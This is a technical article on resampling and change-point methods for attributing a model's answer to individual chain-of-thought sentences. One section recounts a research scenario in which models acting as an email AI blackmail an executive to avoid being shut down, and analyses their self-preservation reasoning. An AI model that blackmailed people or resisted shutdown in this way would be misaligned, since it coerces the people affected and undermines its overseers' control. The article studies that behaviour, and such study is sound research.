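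Another language model sorted the sentences by function. Those that stated a plan, expressed doubt or backtracked ("Wait, I made a mistake earlier") had higher counterfactual importance than those that recalled facts or did calculations. The pattern also held in a model with 8 billion parameters.

An older test that takes less compute gives a different ranking. It interrupts the trace after each sentence, appends words such as "Therefore, the final answer is", and records the model's immediate answer. Bogdan and colleagues found that calculations caused the largest shifts in this test. The test measures what the model can already answer at each point, so it gives a high score to the sentence that completes a result but not to an earlier one that made the result likely.

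The difference is clearest in a problem that asks how many binary digits the base-16 number 66666 has. The model began with a shortcut, counting four binary digits for each of the five base-16 digits, which gives 20. The correct answer is 19, because the first digit, 6, is 110 in binary and needs only three. The proportion of correct rollouts fell from sentence 6 to sentence 12, then rose sharply at sentence 13, where the model proposed converting the number to decimal first. Forced answers did not show this rise, because the model had not yet done the conversion and had only the shortcut to use.

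Resampling measures how much the answer depends on the model having written this sentence rather than what it would otherwise have written. A step can therefore be necessary and still have low counterfactual importance. Once the model has written that it will convert the number to decimal, it will do the multiplication in nearly every rollout, so replacing one sentence of the working changes little. For the same reason, if a trace reaches the answer by two separate methods, replacing either one leaves the answer unchanged, and both appear unimportant. Bogdan and colleagues list this as an unsolved problem.

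### How much is noise

With 100 rollouts, an estimated rate near one half has a standard error of √(0.5 × 0.5 / 100) = 0.05. The difference between two such rates has a standard error of about 0.07, so a 95% interval extends roughly 0.14 either way. The effect of 0.39 in the page-counting problem is well outside that range. Four sentences in that problem, including the same planning sentence, had effects between 0.06 and 0.12 on a later check, and any one of those effects could be due to chance. Reducing the standard error of a difference to 0.01 would take 5,000 rollouts in each set.

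The KL divergence has a further problem. Two samples from the same distribution never match exactly, and the divergence counts every mismatch as positive, so a sentence with no effect still gets a score above zero. If there are k possible outcomes, none of them rare, and the two sets contain n₁ and n₂ rollouts, chance alone gives an average of about

```
noise floor ≈ (k − 1)/2 × ( 1/n₁ + 1/n₂ )
```

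The filter makes this worse by removing rollouts from one of the sets. Bogdan and colleagues chose a threshold of 0.8 because it was the median similarity between original sentences and their replacements, so about half of all replacements pass. For some sentences, fewer than ten pass, and the researchers warn that those estimates vary widely.

| Rollouts with the step | Rollouts without it, after filtering | Standard error of a difference in rates near one half | KL noise floor, two outcomes | KL noise floor, six outcomes |
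|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 100 | 0.07 | 0.010 | 0.05 |
| 100 | 50 | 0.09 | 0.015 | 0.08 |
| 100 | 10 | 0.17 | 0.055 | 0.28 |

With ten surviving replacements, noise alone produces more than half the score of a sentence that really moves accuracy from 50% to 70%. This does not undermine the finding about planning sentences. Calculations had fewer differing replacements than plans did, so noise should have inflated their scores more, yet they scored lower.

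Testing every sentence in a long trace also produces false positives. In a trace of 144 sentences, a test at the 5% level would flag about seven that have no effect. Neighbouring sentences also share data, because the rollouts that start after sentence 5 are used both to keep sentence 5 and to replace sentence 6. If those rollouts happen to contain too many correct answers, sentence 5 looks helpful and sentence 6 looks harmful.

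### What it costs

A rollout from a typical point in a 4,200-token trace generates about 2,100 tokens. With 100 rollouts for each of 144 sentences, one trace requires about 30 million generated tokens, or about 7,200 times the length of the original. All 20 traces would require about 600 million.

Wei, Belkhiter and colleagues (2026) say in *Local Causal Attribution of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* that resampling takes significantly more compute than their method, which generates no text. Their method deletes one sentence at a time and measures how probable the rest of the original trace remains, so it needs about one forward pass per sentence. But it explains only a single fixed trace and cannot show what the model would have written instead.

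Another way to reduce compute is to spread the rollouts over many traces. Macar, Bogdan and colleagues (2025) did this in *Thought Branches*, where Qwen3-8B decided whether to interview job candidates. For each version of a résumé, they generated 500 traces but only one rollout from each sentence. They then grouped sentences with similar content into 32 clusters and, for each cluster, averaged the change in the rate of "yes" after its sentences. One rollout gives almost no information about a sentence's effect, but the average over a cluster can be informative. For one résumé, sentences like "But the question is whether he should be interviewed" raised the rate by 7.5 percentage points, perhaps because they distinguished interviewing the candidate from hiring him.

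This design also separates sentences that cause an answer from those that only accompany it. "Therefore, the answer is no" coincided with a final "no" 99% of the time, but its effect was tiny because the earlier text had already led to that answer. The smaller effects call for caution. "So maybe he's too senior" lowered the rate by 2.7 points for one résumé, while "So maybe he's overqualified" raised it by about a point for four others. Even "The candidate is John Smith" had effects ranging from −2.6 to +1.5 points.

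Much of the sampling in a full analysis also covers stretches where the outcome probabilities barely change. Researchers often plot these probabilities as a curve over the whole trace, and *Forking Fast* (2026) is about estimating changes in them more efficiently.

### Similar sentences with different meanings

The similarity threshold determines which rollouts count, but it is only a rough guide to meaning. General-purpose sentence vectors for "12 − 5 = 7" and "12 − 5 = 8" may well be close, because the two sentences share a topic and nearly all their characters. The filter would then discard the second as a repetition, even though it is the kind of replacement that would change the answer. Such errors would mostly affect calculations and could partly explain their low importance. Two sentences that express the same plan in unrelated words could also fall below the threshold, and the comparison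 would then count a paraphrase as a real change.

Setting the threshold at the median also means that half of all replacements always count as different, whether the model mostly rewords the original step or mostly writes steps with a different meaning. A careful study would repeat the analysis at several thresholds and have people or another model judge a sample of the pairs.

### Ideas that come back

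Replacing a sentence may not remove its idea, because the model can write the same thing a few sentences later. Macar and colleagues therefore measure a sentence's resilience, the number of times they have to intervene before its idea stops reappearing. They regenerate the trace from the target sentence onwards and search the new text for the closest match to that sentence. If the match is above the similarity threshold, they add one to the count and regenerate from the match onwards. They stop when no match is above the threshold or the count reaches a maximum.

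A second measure, which they call counterfactual++ importance, uses only rollouts from which the idea has disappeared completely:

```
importance++(S_i) = D_KL[ p(answer | no sentence from position i onwards resembles S_i)
                          || p(answer | S_i kept) ]
```

They applied both measures to a blackmail scenario from Anthropic's research. The model plays Alex, an AI that handles email at a fictional company. The emails show that an executive named Kyle Johnson will wipe Alex at 5 pm and is having an affair. Some models threaten to expose the affair unless he cancels the wipe. Before making the threat, they often write sentences such as "My primary goal is survival", which make it seem that they blackmail him in order to survive.

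Macar and colleagues took 20 traces that led to blackmail from each of four open-weight models released in 2025, and generated 100 rollouts per sentence. Another model sorted the results into six categories, from accepting the shutdown to explicit blackmail. Ordinary counterfactual importance was about the same for every kind of sentence. Counterfactual++ importance was highest for sentences that planned the blackmail and negligible (about 0.001 to 0.003) for sentences about self-preservation. The self-preservation sentences also had the lowest resilience, disappearing after roughly one to four rounds.

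The resilience result is weaker than it sounds. If the idea came back after each regeneration with a fixed probability p, the average count would be p/(1 − p), so counts of one to four correspond to a return probability of 50% to 80%. Some of those returns may be coincidental, because the search takes the best match among many later sentences, and a longer text is more likely to contain a similar sentence by chance.

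### The bias in keeping only some rollouts

Counterfactual++ importance can also mislead in a way that ordinary counterfactual importance cannot, because it selects rollouts based on what happens after the sentence is replaced. Suppose, for example, that after the replacement half of the rollouts move towards a threat and half towards a polite appeal, and that mentioning survival doesn't affect the outcome in either group.

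| Direction of the rollout | Rollouts | Ending in blackmail | Never mentioning survival | Of these, ending in blackmail |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Threat | 50 | 45 (90%) | 10 | 9 |
| Polite appeal | 50 | 5 (10%) | 40 | 4 |
| Total | 100 | 50 (50%) | 50 | 13 (26%) |

Half of all the rollouts end in blackmail, but only 26% of those that never mention survival do. The drift towards a threat is a confounder, because it makes both survival talk and blackmail more likely. Selecting rollouts that never mention survival therefore also favours those that drift less towards a threat, so the difference between the two rates doesn't measure the effect of removing the idea of survival.

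The resilience procedure reduces this bias by regenerating only from the point where the idea returns, which keeps the direction the rollout had already taken. Some bias remains because each regenerated ending must still avoid the idea throughout, and rollouts that reach the maximum count drop out.

The bias is a serious worry for the result about planning. A rollout that never contains anything like "The plan is to threaten Kyle" will rarely end in blackmail, so the plan sentence is almost guaranteed to score as important, however much it contributed to the original trace. For self-preservation, the bias is more likely to create a false effect than to hide a real one, so it cannot easily explain why Macar and colleagues found so little effect. They also inserted self-preservation sentences into traces, which involves no such selection, and the rate of blackmail still hardly changed.

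There are other reasons to read the self-preservation result narrowly. With 100 rollouts in each condition and two common outcomes, chance alone would give a divergence of about 0.01. Scores of 0.001 to 0.003 suggest that the outcome was nearly certain at most of these points, with or without the sentence, which leaves little for any sentence to change. The prompt also describes the coming shutdown at length, so the model still reads about the threat after a sentence about survival is deleted. The experiment is good evidence that stating the goal adds little, but it does not show that the model lacks the goal. Macar and colleagues acknowledge that an internal representation may differ from what the text shows.

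### Edits the model would never write

Many earlier studies changed a chain of thought by inserting sentences the researchers had written. If the model would hardly ever write such a sentence at that point, the intervention is off-policy, and the model's response may reflect how odd the sentence is. An on-policy edit uses text the model would plausibly have produced there. To make one, researchers sample many next sentences from the model and pick those that express the meaning they want.

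Macar and colleagues compared on-policy and off-policy sentences in the blackmail scenario and in a related one about whistleblowing. They inserted sentences that did things such as express doubt, raise ethical concerns or suggest a pause. The off-policy sentences came from the researchers' writing, other models' traces, and the same model's traces in other contexts. Sentences from all three sources mostly had effects close to zero. On-policy sentences had larger effects, and for some targets they eliminated the harmful behaviour.

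The difference was smaller in the text just after the insertion. In the blackmail scenario, the model ignored 24.5% of the handwritten sentences and 11.4% of the on-policy ones, but it changed its plan about equally often, after 64.7% and 67.4% of them. On mathematics problems, it ignored only 9.2% of the handwritten sentences but 32.3% of the on-policy ones, so on-policy text does not always have a stronger effect.

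Handwritten and on-policy sentences also differ in content. A typical handwritten insertion, "Actually, I'm not sure about this", could go anywhere. The model wrote one on-policy sentence, "However, that's speculative", right after a far-fetched idea about how someone might get hold of Kyle's passcode. On-policy sentences may work better because they raise a specific objection rather than because they are more probable. One experiment supports this reading: an AI agent with access to the model's token probabilities composed the insertions, and they were still less effective than on-policy sentences.

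A related technique, used in *Superficial Reflection or Genuine Thought?* (2025), replaces a step with a corrupted or incompatible one, regenerates the rest, and counts the original step as important if chains that had succeeded now often fail. When the researchers used this score to prune redundant steps from traces for ten questions, the average score of the remaining steps rose from 0.41 to 0.88. The technique tests whether the model recovers from an error. But a chain may fail because of the inserted error and not the loss of the original step, so the score can overstate what the step contributed.

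On-policy edits can only test sentences that the model sometimes writes at a given point. If it never writes one with the desired meaning, there is nothing to select, and the effect of such a sentence remains unknown.

### Replaying the same luck

Even if we know that a sentence raises the rate of blackmail from 40% to 50%, we don't know whether a particular trace would have ended in blackmail without it. We can try to answer this with the Gumbel-max counterfactuals introduced earlier. After editing the trace, we regenerate the rest with the same sampling noise, so that any difference in the text comes from the edit rather than from new random draws.

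*Counterfactual Token Generation in Large Language Models* illustrates this with a story about Captain Lyra, who finds a golden island and ends up with nothing. The researchers changed her name to Maeve in the first sentence and regenerated the rest. The story departed from the original after a few words when they used fresh noise, but with the same noise it continued word for word for a while before diverging, and Maeve was reunited with a lost love. Across 4,000 edited replies from two models, reusing the noise produced text closer to the original on average than fresh noise did. To recreate the noise for every token, the program only has to save the random number generator's state at each step.

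The method in *Gumbel Counterfactual Generation From Language Models* infers the sampling noise when nobody saved it. At each position, it draws a total (logit plus noise) for the token that was sampled, then draws a total for every other token, conditional on that total being lower, and subtracts the logits to get the noise. The paper applies this method to an edit of GPT2-XL that was meant to make the model place the Louvre in Rome instead of Paris. The edit also changed the continuations of unrelated Wikipedia sentences, by about 10–15% in edit distance.

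The Gumbel-max construction tends to preserve the original token when the sampling noise is reused. Suppose the model chose A over B when their probabilities were 0.6 and 0.4, and an edit changes these to 0.7 and 0.3. Fresh sampling would give B 30% of the time. With the same noise, the model always chooses A again, because A has become more likely relative to B. This property, called counterfactual stability, is an assumption about how the sampler works and does not follow from the probabilities. It can fail under top-k and top-p, two common sampling settings that exclude unlikely tokens.

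Beckers (2025), in *Large Language Models as Nondeterministic Causal Models*, shows how much depends on such assumptions. The following version of his example uses invented numbers. A model answers "yes" in 40% of rollouts with a certain step and 50% of rollouts without it. Two samplers could both produce these rates:

| What the noise leads to | Sampler A | Sampler B |
|---|---|---|
| "yes" with the step, "no" without it | 40% | 0% |
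| "no" with the step, "yes" without it | 50% | 10% |
| "yes" either way | 0% | 40% |
| "no" either way | 10% | 50% |

Suppose the trace contains the step and ends in "yes". Without the step, it would certainly have ended in "no" under sampler A, and certainly would not have under sampler B. Rollouts cannot be used to tell the two samplers apart, because each rollout either has the step or lacks it, and both samplers give the same rates in each case. If the answer is a single token, the Gumbel-max construction behaves like sampler B, but this result depends on someone having chosen that construction.

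Beckers concludes that it is better to treat each draw as truly random. The original run then provides no information about what would have happened after a different prompt, and the right answer is the distribution from fresh rollouts, here 50% "yes". This approach needs no access to the sampler, so it works for commercial models. He adds that a bias towards the original output is unhelpful for explanation, where the aim is often to find a small change that leads to a very different result. However, his proposal is a choice about what the question should mean, and it is no more testable than the alternative.

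None of this affects the average. Both samplers give the same total effect, a fall of 10 percentage points in the rate of "yes". Researchers can therefore share noise between the two sets of rollouts purely to get a more precise estimate:

```
Var( X − Y ) = Var( X ) + Var( Y ) − 2 Cov( X, Y )
```

If the outcomes of paired rollouts have a correlation of 0.5, the standard error of the difference falls from 0.07 to 0.05, as if there were twice as many rollouts. *Cord* (2026), which is about a different kind of text generator, proves that sharing noise between two randomly chosen settings reduces the variance of their difference by twice the variance that the noise causes in the average result. In *Evaluation of Large Language Models via Coupled Token Generation* (2025), sharing noise reduced the number of samples needed to compare models on benchmarks. *Scoring What Matters* (2026) notes that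 sharing noise can also change the rankings when people compare models' answers in pairs.

The saving is probably small for long chains of thought. Once the edited text is one token longer or shorter than the original, the noise that helped pick a verb in one version helps pick a comma in the other, and the two rollouts soon have little in common. Even when the positions line up, replaying the noise can favor the same token after its meaning has changed. *Abstract Counterfactuals for Language Model Agents* describes an agent in a text game that meets a bear and chooses option 2, to hide. In the altered game it meets a lion, and option 2 is to face the animal. The same noise makes "2" more likely again, though a cautious agent should hide. The paper proposes classifying each action by its meaning, such as cautious or brave, and carrying that over instead. This method needs only samples from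 the model. An expert or another language model can supply the categories, but the choice of categories can change the counterfactual.

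## Finding when the outcome becomes settled

Comparing rollouts with and without a step gives a single estimate of that step's effect. Researchers can also resample from every position in a trace and record how often each answer follows, which gives an outcome distribution for each position. These distributions often change little over long stretches and then shift within a few words. Once one answer has nearly all the probability, the outcome is settled, even if the model continues writing.

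### Forking tokens

Bigelow, Holtzman and colleagues (2024) introduced this kind of analysis in *Forking Paths in Neural Text Generation*. They had GPT-3.5 answer each question by greedy decoding, which gave a fixed text called the base path. At each position, they took up to ten possible next tokens with a probability of at least 5%, added each one to the base path before that position, and generated 30 rollouts from there. A second model extracted each rollout's final answer.

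```
o(t, w) = distribution of final answers when token w comes at position t
o(t)    = sum over w of  p( w | base path before t ) · o(t, w)
```

In one example, the model had to identify an American actress born on June 19, 1972. Rollouts from early tokens most often ended with Robin Tunney, the correct answer. At token 34, the base path named Mia Sara instead, and almost every rollout from there ended with her name. Bigelow and colleagues call such a token a forking token. Some forking tokens looked much less important. In one arithmetic problem, the likely answer depended on whether the model wrote an opening bracket or the word "by".

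To find forks automatically, they reduced each distribution to its distance from the first one and fitted these distances with a Bayesian model made of straight segments with jumps between them. The share of questions with at least one jump ranged from 0% on a coin-flip puzzle to 63% on a task about joining the last letters of names, with 43% on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice test. Each task had only 30 questions, so these percentages are rough. The distance measure also misses some forks. If the language model starts by giving A, B and C equal probability, certainty about A and certainty about B are equally far from the start, so the measure doesn't detect a switch from one to the other.

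A trace can also pass a fork without any visible shift if an unlikely token that would have changed the answer was not sampled. Bigelow and colleagues estimated the chance of sampling through the whole base path without drawing a token that moves the outcome distribution by more than a set distance. With two possible answers, that distance corresponds to a shift of about 42 percentage points. The average chance of avoiding such a token was between 13% and 33% in every task, so a typical reply was likely to contain at least one large fork. These results come from GPT-3.5, an old model, and stronger models may be steadier on questions this easy.

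### Dividing the series into segments

Change-point methods divide a series into segments within which the data look roughly constant. Adding segments always improves the fit, so the methods charge a penalty for each one. Killick, Fearnhead and Eckley (2011), in *Optimal detection of changepoints with a linear computational cost*, minimise

```
total = sum over segments of C(segment)  +  β × (number of change points)
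```

where C measures how badly a single distribution fits a segment, and β is the penalty. When the data are counts of answers, a natural choice for C is the negative log-likelihood, with n_k for the number of rollouts in the segment that end in answer k and n for all of them:

```
C = − sum over answers k of  n_k · log( n_k / n )
```

Suppose six positions have ten rollouts each, and the numbers of rollouts ending in "yes" are 5, 6, 4, 9, 10 and 9. The table uses a penalty of 4.

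| Change points | Cost of fit | Penalty | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 35.8 | 0 | 35.8 |
| After position 3 | 28.1 | 4 | 32.1 |
| After positions 2 and 3 | 27.8 | 8 | 35.8 |

The method marks a change point at the jump from 4 to 9 but not at the drop from 6 to 4. It would mark both with a penalty of 0.2 and neither with a penalty of 8.

A series of n positions has 2ⁿ⁻¹ possible segmentations, far too many to try one by one. Dynamic programming finds the best one by building it up from shorter stretches. If F(t) is the lowest possible total for the first t positions, then

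```
F(0) = −β
F(t) = min over s < t of  [ F(s) + C(s+1, ..., t) + β ]
```

The program computes F(1), F(2) and so on, stores the best s each time, and recovers the change points by working backwards from the end. Killick and colleagues' algorithm, PELT (pruned exact linear time), also permanently discards s as a candidate for the last change point if F(s) + C(s+1, ..., t) is at least F(t). Splitting a segment never makes the fit worse, so whatever data come later, a last change at t will do at least as well as one at s.

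PELT still finds the exact minimum, and its running time grows in proportion to n if change points keep appearing as the series gets longer. This speed hardly matters for language models, because even without pruning, a trace of 1,000 positions needs about half a million evaluations of C, which take almost no compute compared with generating the rollouts.

### Getting more from fewer rollouts

*Forking Fast*, from August 2026, used PELT to reduce the amount of sampling. Silico, an autonomous AI agent, did the research and drafted the paper under human direction. The paper analysed answers to 100 multiple-choice questions from two models with 8 billion parameters, resampling Llama-3-8B-Instruct at every token and a distilled DeepSeek reasoning model at every sentence. It used 200 rollouts for each likely next token, generating 1.77 billion tokens in total.

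Most of the jitter in curves based on few rollouts was due to chance. Noise from independent draws should fall with the square root of their number, so doubling the rollouts should divide it by 1.41. In a test on two questions with 1,000 rollouts, doubling the rollouts divided it by 1.40. As the number of rollouts grew, the curves became smooth almost everywhere but stayed sharp at the forks.

Neighbouring positions therefore carry much the same information, so a program can pool them. The method first runs PELT to find the forks. It then averages the counts at each position with those nearby, giving closer positions more weight and never averaging across a fork. It chooses PELT's penalty and the width of the averaging by testing how well four fifths of the rollouts predict the rest. The table shows, for the Llama model, how many times more rollouts it would take to reach the same accuracy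 from the raw counts.

| Rollouts for each likely next token | Gain when sampling at every token | Gain when sampling at every fourth token |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 22.1× | 5.0× |
| 30 | 7.3× | 3.3× |
| 100 | 1.6× | 1.0× |

Smoothing helps least at the forks, which are usually what researchers want to find. It improved accuracy near forks that moved at least 10% of the probability, made no difference when the threshold was 15%, and was slightly less accurate than the raw data when the threshold was 20%. A likely reason is that if PELT places a fork a few tokens too early or too late, smoothing averages values from both sides of the jump, and the resulting error grows with the size of the jump. The method's 90% intervals contained the observed values only 48% to 64% of the time, and the paper advises against using them.

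Sampling at fewer positions increases the error near forks. With 30 rollouts, the error rose from 0.067 with sampling at every fourth token to 0.094 at every eighth and 0.159 at every sixteenth, then levelled off because the analysis missed the fork altogether. Even when sparse sampling detects a shift, we can't tell which of the skipped tokens produced it.

The smoothed curve can also be accurate when the change points are wrong. Without PELT, averaging alone kept 93–96% of the overall improvement, although it blurred the forks. Silico also found a bug in ruptures, a Python library for change-point detection, that silently replaced some custom cost functions with a least-squares cost and so changed the number of segments. Anyone who wants to interpret the forks has to check them separately.

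### Changes that come from searching

Searching many positions for the largest change will always find one, even if the probability of a correct answer never changes. Suppose this probability is 0.5 at each of 144 positions. With 100 rollouts per position, the difference between the observed rates at two neighbouring positions has a standard error of 0.07, and the largest of the 143 differences will typically be about 0.2. An ordinary test of that one difference gives a p-value of about 0.005.

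Jewell, Fearnhead and Witten (2019), in *Testing for a Change in Mean After Changepoint Detection*, explain that the usual test fails because the same data are used to choose where to apply it. Carrington and Fearnhead (2024), in *Post-selection inference for quantifying uncertainty in changes in variance*, describe the same problem for changes in spread. The corrected tests calculate how often a difference this large would arise by chance among data sets in which the search would find the same changepoint. The test by Jewell and colleagues, which they tried on chromosome data, assumes normally distributed noise of constant size, but the noise in rollout counts shrinks as one answer approaches certainty.

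Language models allow a simpler solution, because researchers can always generate more data. They can use one set of rollouts to locate a change and then measure its size with new rollouts from just before and just after it.

### How much the probability can move

If the model samples the trace itself, with the same settings as the rollouts, the series of outcome probabilities has a useful mathematical property. Write V(t) for the probability of a particular final answer, given the text up to position t. This is already an average over the possible next tokens:

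```
V(t) = sum over w of  p(w) · V( t+1, if the next token is w )
```

The probability can go up or down at the next token, but its expected change is zero. A series with this property is called a martingale. Because the expected change is zero, the expected squared change at one step equals the expected rise in V²:

```
E[ ( V(t+1) − V(t) )² ]  =  E[ V(t+1)² ] − V(t)²
```

Summing over all the steps cancels everything except the first and last terms. At the end of the trace T, the answer either is or is not the one in question, so V(T) is 1 or 0 and equals its own square. Its expected value is V(0), which gives

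```
sum over t of  E[ ( V(t+1) − V(t) )² ]  =  V(0) − V(0)²  =  V(0) · ( 1 − V(0) )
```

The right-hand side is the variance of the outcome, counting the answer as 1 and anything else as 0. *BRIAR* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) proves this identity for reasoning traces. *Belief Movement, Uncertainty Reduction, & Rational Updating* (Augenblick and Rabin, 2019) used it earlier to test whether people change their minds rationally.

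Suppose the probability of "yes" starts at 0.5, moves to 0.8 or 0.2 with equal chance, and then goes to 1 or 0.

```
Step 1    0.5 → 0.8 or 0.2                            0.3²  = 0.09
Step 2    0.8 → 1, with probability 0.8               0.2²  = 0.04
          0.8 → 0, with probability 0.2               0.8²  = 0.64
          average: 0.8 × 0.04 + 0.2 × 0.64                  = 0.16
          (starting from 0.2 gives the same average)
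Total     0.09 + 0.16  =  0.25  =  0.5 × (1 − 0.5)
```

The first step accounts for 36% of the variance and the second for 64%. The shares add up to 100%, so they show how much of the uncertainty each stage of the reasoning resolved. Counterfactual importance scores have no such fixed total. However, the total is fixed only for the average over many traces. The squared changes in a single trace add up to 0.13 if it goes from 0.5 to 0.8 to 1, and to 0.73 if it goes from 0.5 to 0.8 to 0.

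Repeated large swings must therefore be rare. Augenblick and Rabin show that when the probability starts at 0.5, the squared changes add up to more than 2.69 in at most 5% of cases. If a model's traces often exceed this, something is wrong with the measurement, and the usual cause would be noise. With 100 rollouts at each position and a probability near one half, noise adds about 0.005 to each squared change. Over 144 sentences this comes to 0.72, almost three times the true total of 0.25. Splitting the rollouts into two halves fixes this by giving two estimates of each change. Their errors are independent, so their product equals the squared change on average.

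The identity also shows where rollouts are most useful. The expected squared change in V at the next step can't exceed V(1 − V), which is close to zero once the answer is nearly certain. Uncertainty about the next token is a poor guide to where rollouts are useful because, as Yang and colleagues point out, the wording of a phrase like "Wait, should I re-check" may be uncertain long after the answer is settled. BRIAR, their training method, directs 85% of its extra sampling to points where the probability of success is between 0.15 and 0.85.

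### Why a greedy base path is different

The expected change is zero only when the next token comes from the same distribution as the rollouts. *Trust Region Masking for Long-Horizon LLM Reinforcement Learning* (2025) states this condition explicitly in a lemma. Greedy decoding breaks it. Suppose the next token is A with probability 0.6 or B with probability 0.4, and the chance of "yes" is 0.9 after A and 0.1 after B. The chance of "yes" before the token is chosen is then 0.58. Sampling raises it by 0.32 60% of the time and lowers it by 0.48 the other 40%, so the average change is zero. Greedy decoding always picks A, so the chance of "yes" always rises by 0.32.

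Bigelow and colleagues used greedy base paths, as did *Forking Fast*. The forks they found are real features of those texts, but on such paths the squared changes need not add up to the variance, and a steady drift towards one answer may come from greedy decoding.

Choosing traces by how they ended also creates an upward drift in the average probability of that ending. In the two-step example, traces that end in "yes" pass through 0.8 four times out of five, so their average probability of "yes" after the first step is 0.68 instead of 0.5. Macar and colleagues selected traces that led to blackmail, so the probability of blackmail has to rise on average, whatever the sentences contain.

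### When the answer becomes readable

Rollouts show what the model would eventually answer, while *Reasoning Theater* (Boppana, Ma and colleagues, 2026) examined how early an observer can find out the final answer from the activations or the text. It compared three methods at points throughout each trace from DeepSeek-R1, which has 671 billion parameters, and OpenAI's GPT-OSS 120B. A probe, which is a small trained network, predicted the final answer from the activations for all the tokens so far. Forced answering cut the trace short and made the model choose an answer immediately. A separate language model read the text so far and reported which answer, if any, the text had indicated.

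On MMLU-Redux, where most questions need only recall, the probe and the forced answers were accurate from the start of the trace, and the text monitor caught up much later. On GPQA-Diamond, which has graduate-level science questions, all three started low and improved together. Boppana and colleagues measured how much the change in accuracy over the trace differed between the probe and the monitor. For DeepSeek-R1, the difference was 0.417 on MMLU-Redux and 0.012 on GPQA-Diamond. For GPT-OSS, it was 0.435 and 0.227, so this model's text lagged behind its activations on GPQA-Diamond too.

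They call reasoning performative when the model keeps deliberating in writing after its activations already reveal a confident answer. In one case, the probe was more than 90% confident from the first step, but the model wrote that it needed to "recall" a term and went through all four options three times. However, the gap between the probe and the monitor is partly due to the monitor's instructions, which were to give no answer until the text indicated one. A careful writer who leans towards B may reasonably check the other options before saying so.

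Some expressions of doubt reflected real uncertainty. In 215 of 522 DeepSeek-R1 traces on the easy questions, the probe's confidence never fell below 90%, and these traces had less than half as many reconsiderations, realisations and reversals per step as the others. But the researchers could not establish whether such remarks came before or after shifts in the probe's confidence, because the order varied with the model, the data set, how large a shift they required and how many steps they searched.

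In *Beyond the Commitment Boundary*, Scalena, Candussio and colleagues (2026) used forced answers to look for a single decisive sentence. They define the commitment boundary as the sentence after which the model's confidence in its forced answer rises most. Some sentence always has the largest rise, but in OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b that rise was typically 4.6 times the second largest, which noise would be unlikely to produce. The boundary came after 13–23% of the tokens in many of the traces from Google's Gemma 4, and after 43–68% in gpt-oss-20b. The researchers kept only traces in which reasoning raised the model's confidence by at least 0.5, so these figures exclude questions the model could answer immediately.

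They then altered numbers in gpt-oss-20b's reasoning on competition mathematics. Changing 20% of the numbers up to the boundary left the answer intact in 61% of runs, compared with 95% for numbers after it. When they changed half of the numbers, the figures were 27% and 72%. The later text clearly matters less, but the answer still depends on it to some extent, since changing half of the later numbers changed the answer in 28% of runs. The comparison is uneven, because the model could still read the intact first part when the later numbers were wrong, but the runs with errors in the first part contained no later text.

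Under another definition, the outcome can settle later. *How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models* (2026) counts an arithmetic answer as settled only once the forced answer is correct and stays correct. By this standard, answers settled near the end of the trace. Models could often give the right answer before writing any reasoning, but their forced answers became less accurate before the answer settled.

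### A date without a cause

A jump means something different in each of these curves. In a series of rollouts along a trace the model sampled, a jump is the total effect of the text at that point. A forced-answer curve can jump when the model finishes a routine calculation, yet not jump at the decision that led to it, as happened with the proposal to convert to decimal in the binary-digits problem. *Drop the Act* (2026) therefore uses the forced-answer date only to measure timing, and treats whether the written steps caused the model's computation as a separate question.

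In *When Does a Language Model Commit?* (2026), Zhang, Chen and colleagues compute the probability that Qwen3-4B-Instruct assigns to complete "yes" and "no" verdicts at each point in a short, structured reply, without interrupting the model. The model's preference settled on the eventual answer an average of 17 to 31 tokens before that answer appeared in the text, including in some cases where the answer was wrong. They also point out that greedy rollouts cannot show when a decision was made on a greedy trace, because each rollout reproduces the rest of the trace and so makes the answer look settled from the first token.

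A probe can also detect an answer that is not yet influencing what the model writes. The activations might contain a tentative result that later layers do not use, or features of the question that correlate with a certain answer. Only an intervention can rule this out, and the results so far are mixed. When Zhang and colleagues altered activations to shift the preference between "yes" and "no", the measured preference moved but the written answer did not reliably change. In *When Reasoning Traces Become Performative* (2026), removing the direction associated with the answer token changed whether the answer was correct in up to 55% of cases for a 32-billion-parameter DeepSeek model on one logic task. This is evidence that the direction influences the answer, although removing part of an activation can also cause errors by disrupting other computations.

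Even a well-measured jump in the rollouts doesn't show how a step changed the outcome. The proposal to convert to decimal might have helped because the model then did the conversion, or because merely mentioning a second method made the model less likely to rely on the shortcut. The outcome series would look the same in both cases. Distinguishing them requires holding some later steps fixed while changing the proposal.

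## Separating direct influence from influence through later steps

Comparing traces that share a later step but differ in an earlier one often gives the wrong answer about the earlier step's direct influence, because the text between the two steps depends on the earlier one and influences the later one. Epidemiologists have the same problem when they study patients whose treatment changes over time. Their solution also works for generated text, though it has a drawback.

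### A middle step that is both effect and cause

Suppose a model has reached a first answer to a mathematics problem. In some traces it then proposes checking the answer by another method (step S1). It may find a mistake (L), and it may redo the calculation (S2). With invented numbers:

```
P( L )             =  0.8 with S1,  0.3 without
P( S2 )            =  0.9 with L,   0.1 without
P( right answer )  =  0.2 + 0.4·L + 0.2·S2
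```

L and S2 each equal 1 if the trace contains its step and 0 if it doesn't. How much more often would the model be right if it always wrote both S1 and S2 than if it never wrote either?

Traces with both steps are right 79% of the time and traces with neither 22%. This difference of 0.57 overstates the effect of the two steps, because L is a confounder that makes both S2 and a right answer more likely. The model mostly redoes the calculation (S2) after finding a mistake (L), so 97% of the traces with both steps contain L, compared with 5% of those with neither.

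The usual remedy is to adjust for L by comparing only traces that agree on it. Among traces with L, the model is right 80% of the time with both steps and 60% with neither. Among traces without L, the figures are 40% and 20%. The difference is 20 percentage points in each group, which understates the combined effect of the two steps. L is also the mediator through which S1 affects the answer, so comparing traces with the same L removes S1's effect.

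The correct calculation lets S1 change how often L appears, and ignores how often the model writes S2 after L. If the model always wrote both steps, L would appear 80% of the time, and the answer would be right with probability 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.4 = 0.72. If it wrote neither, the probability would be 0.3 × 0.6 + 0.7 × 0.2 = 0.32, so the true difference is 0.40.

In *Causal Inference*, Hernán and Robins (2020) call this pattern treatment-confounder feedback. Their example is HIV treatment, where doctors decide whether to treat a patient partly by the patient's CD4 count, a measure of immune health, and earlier treatment raises that count.

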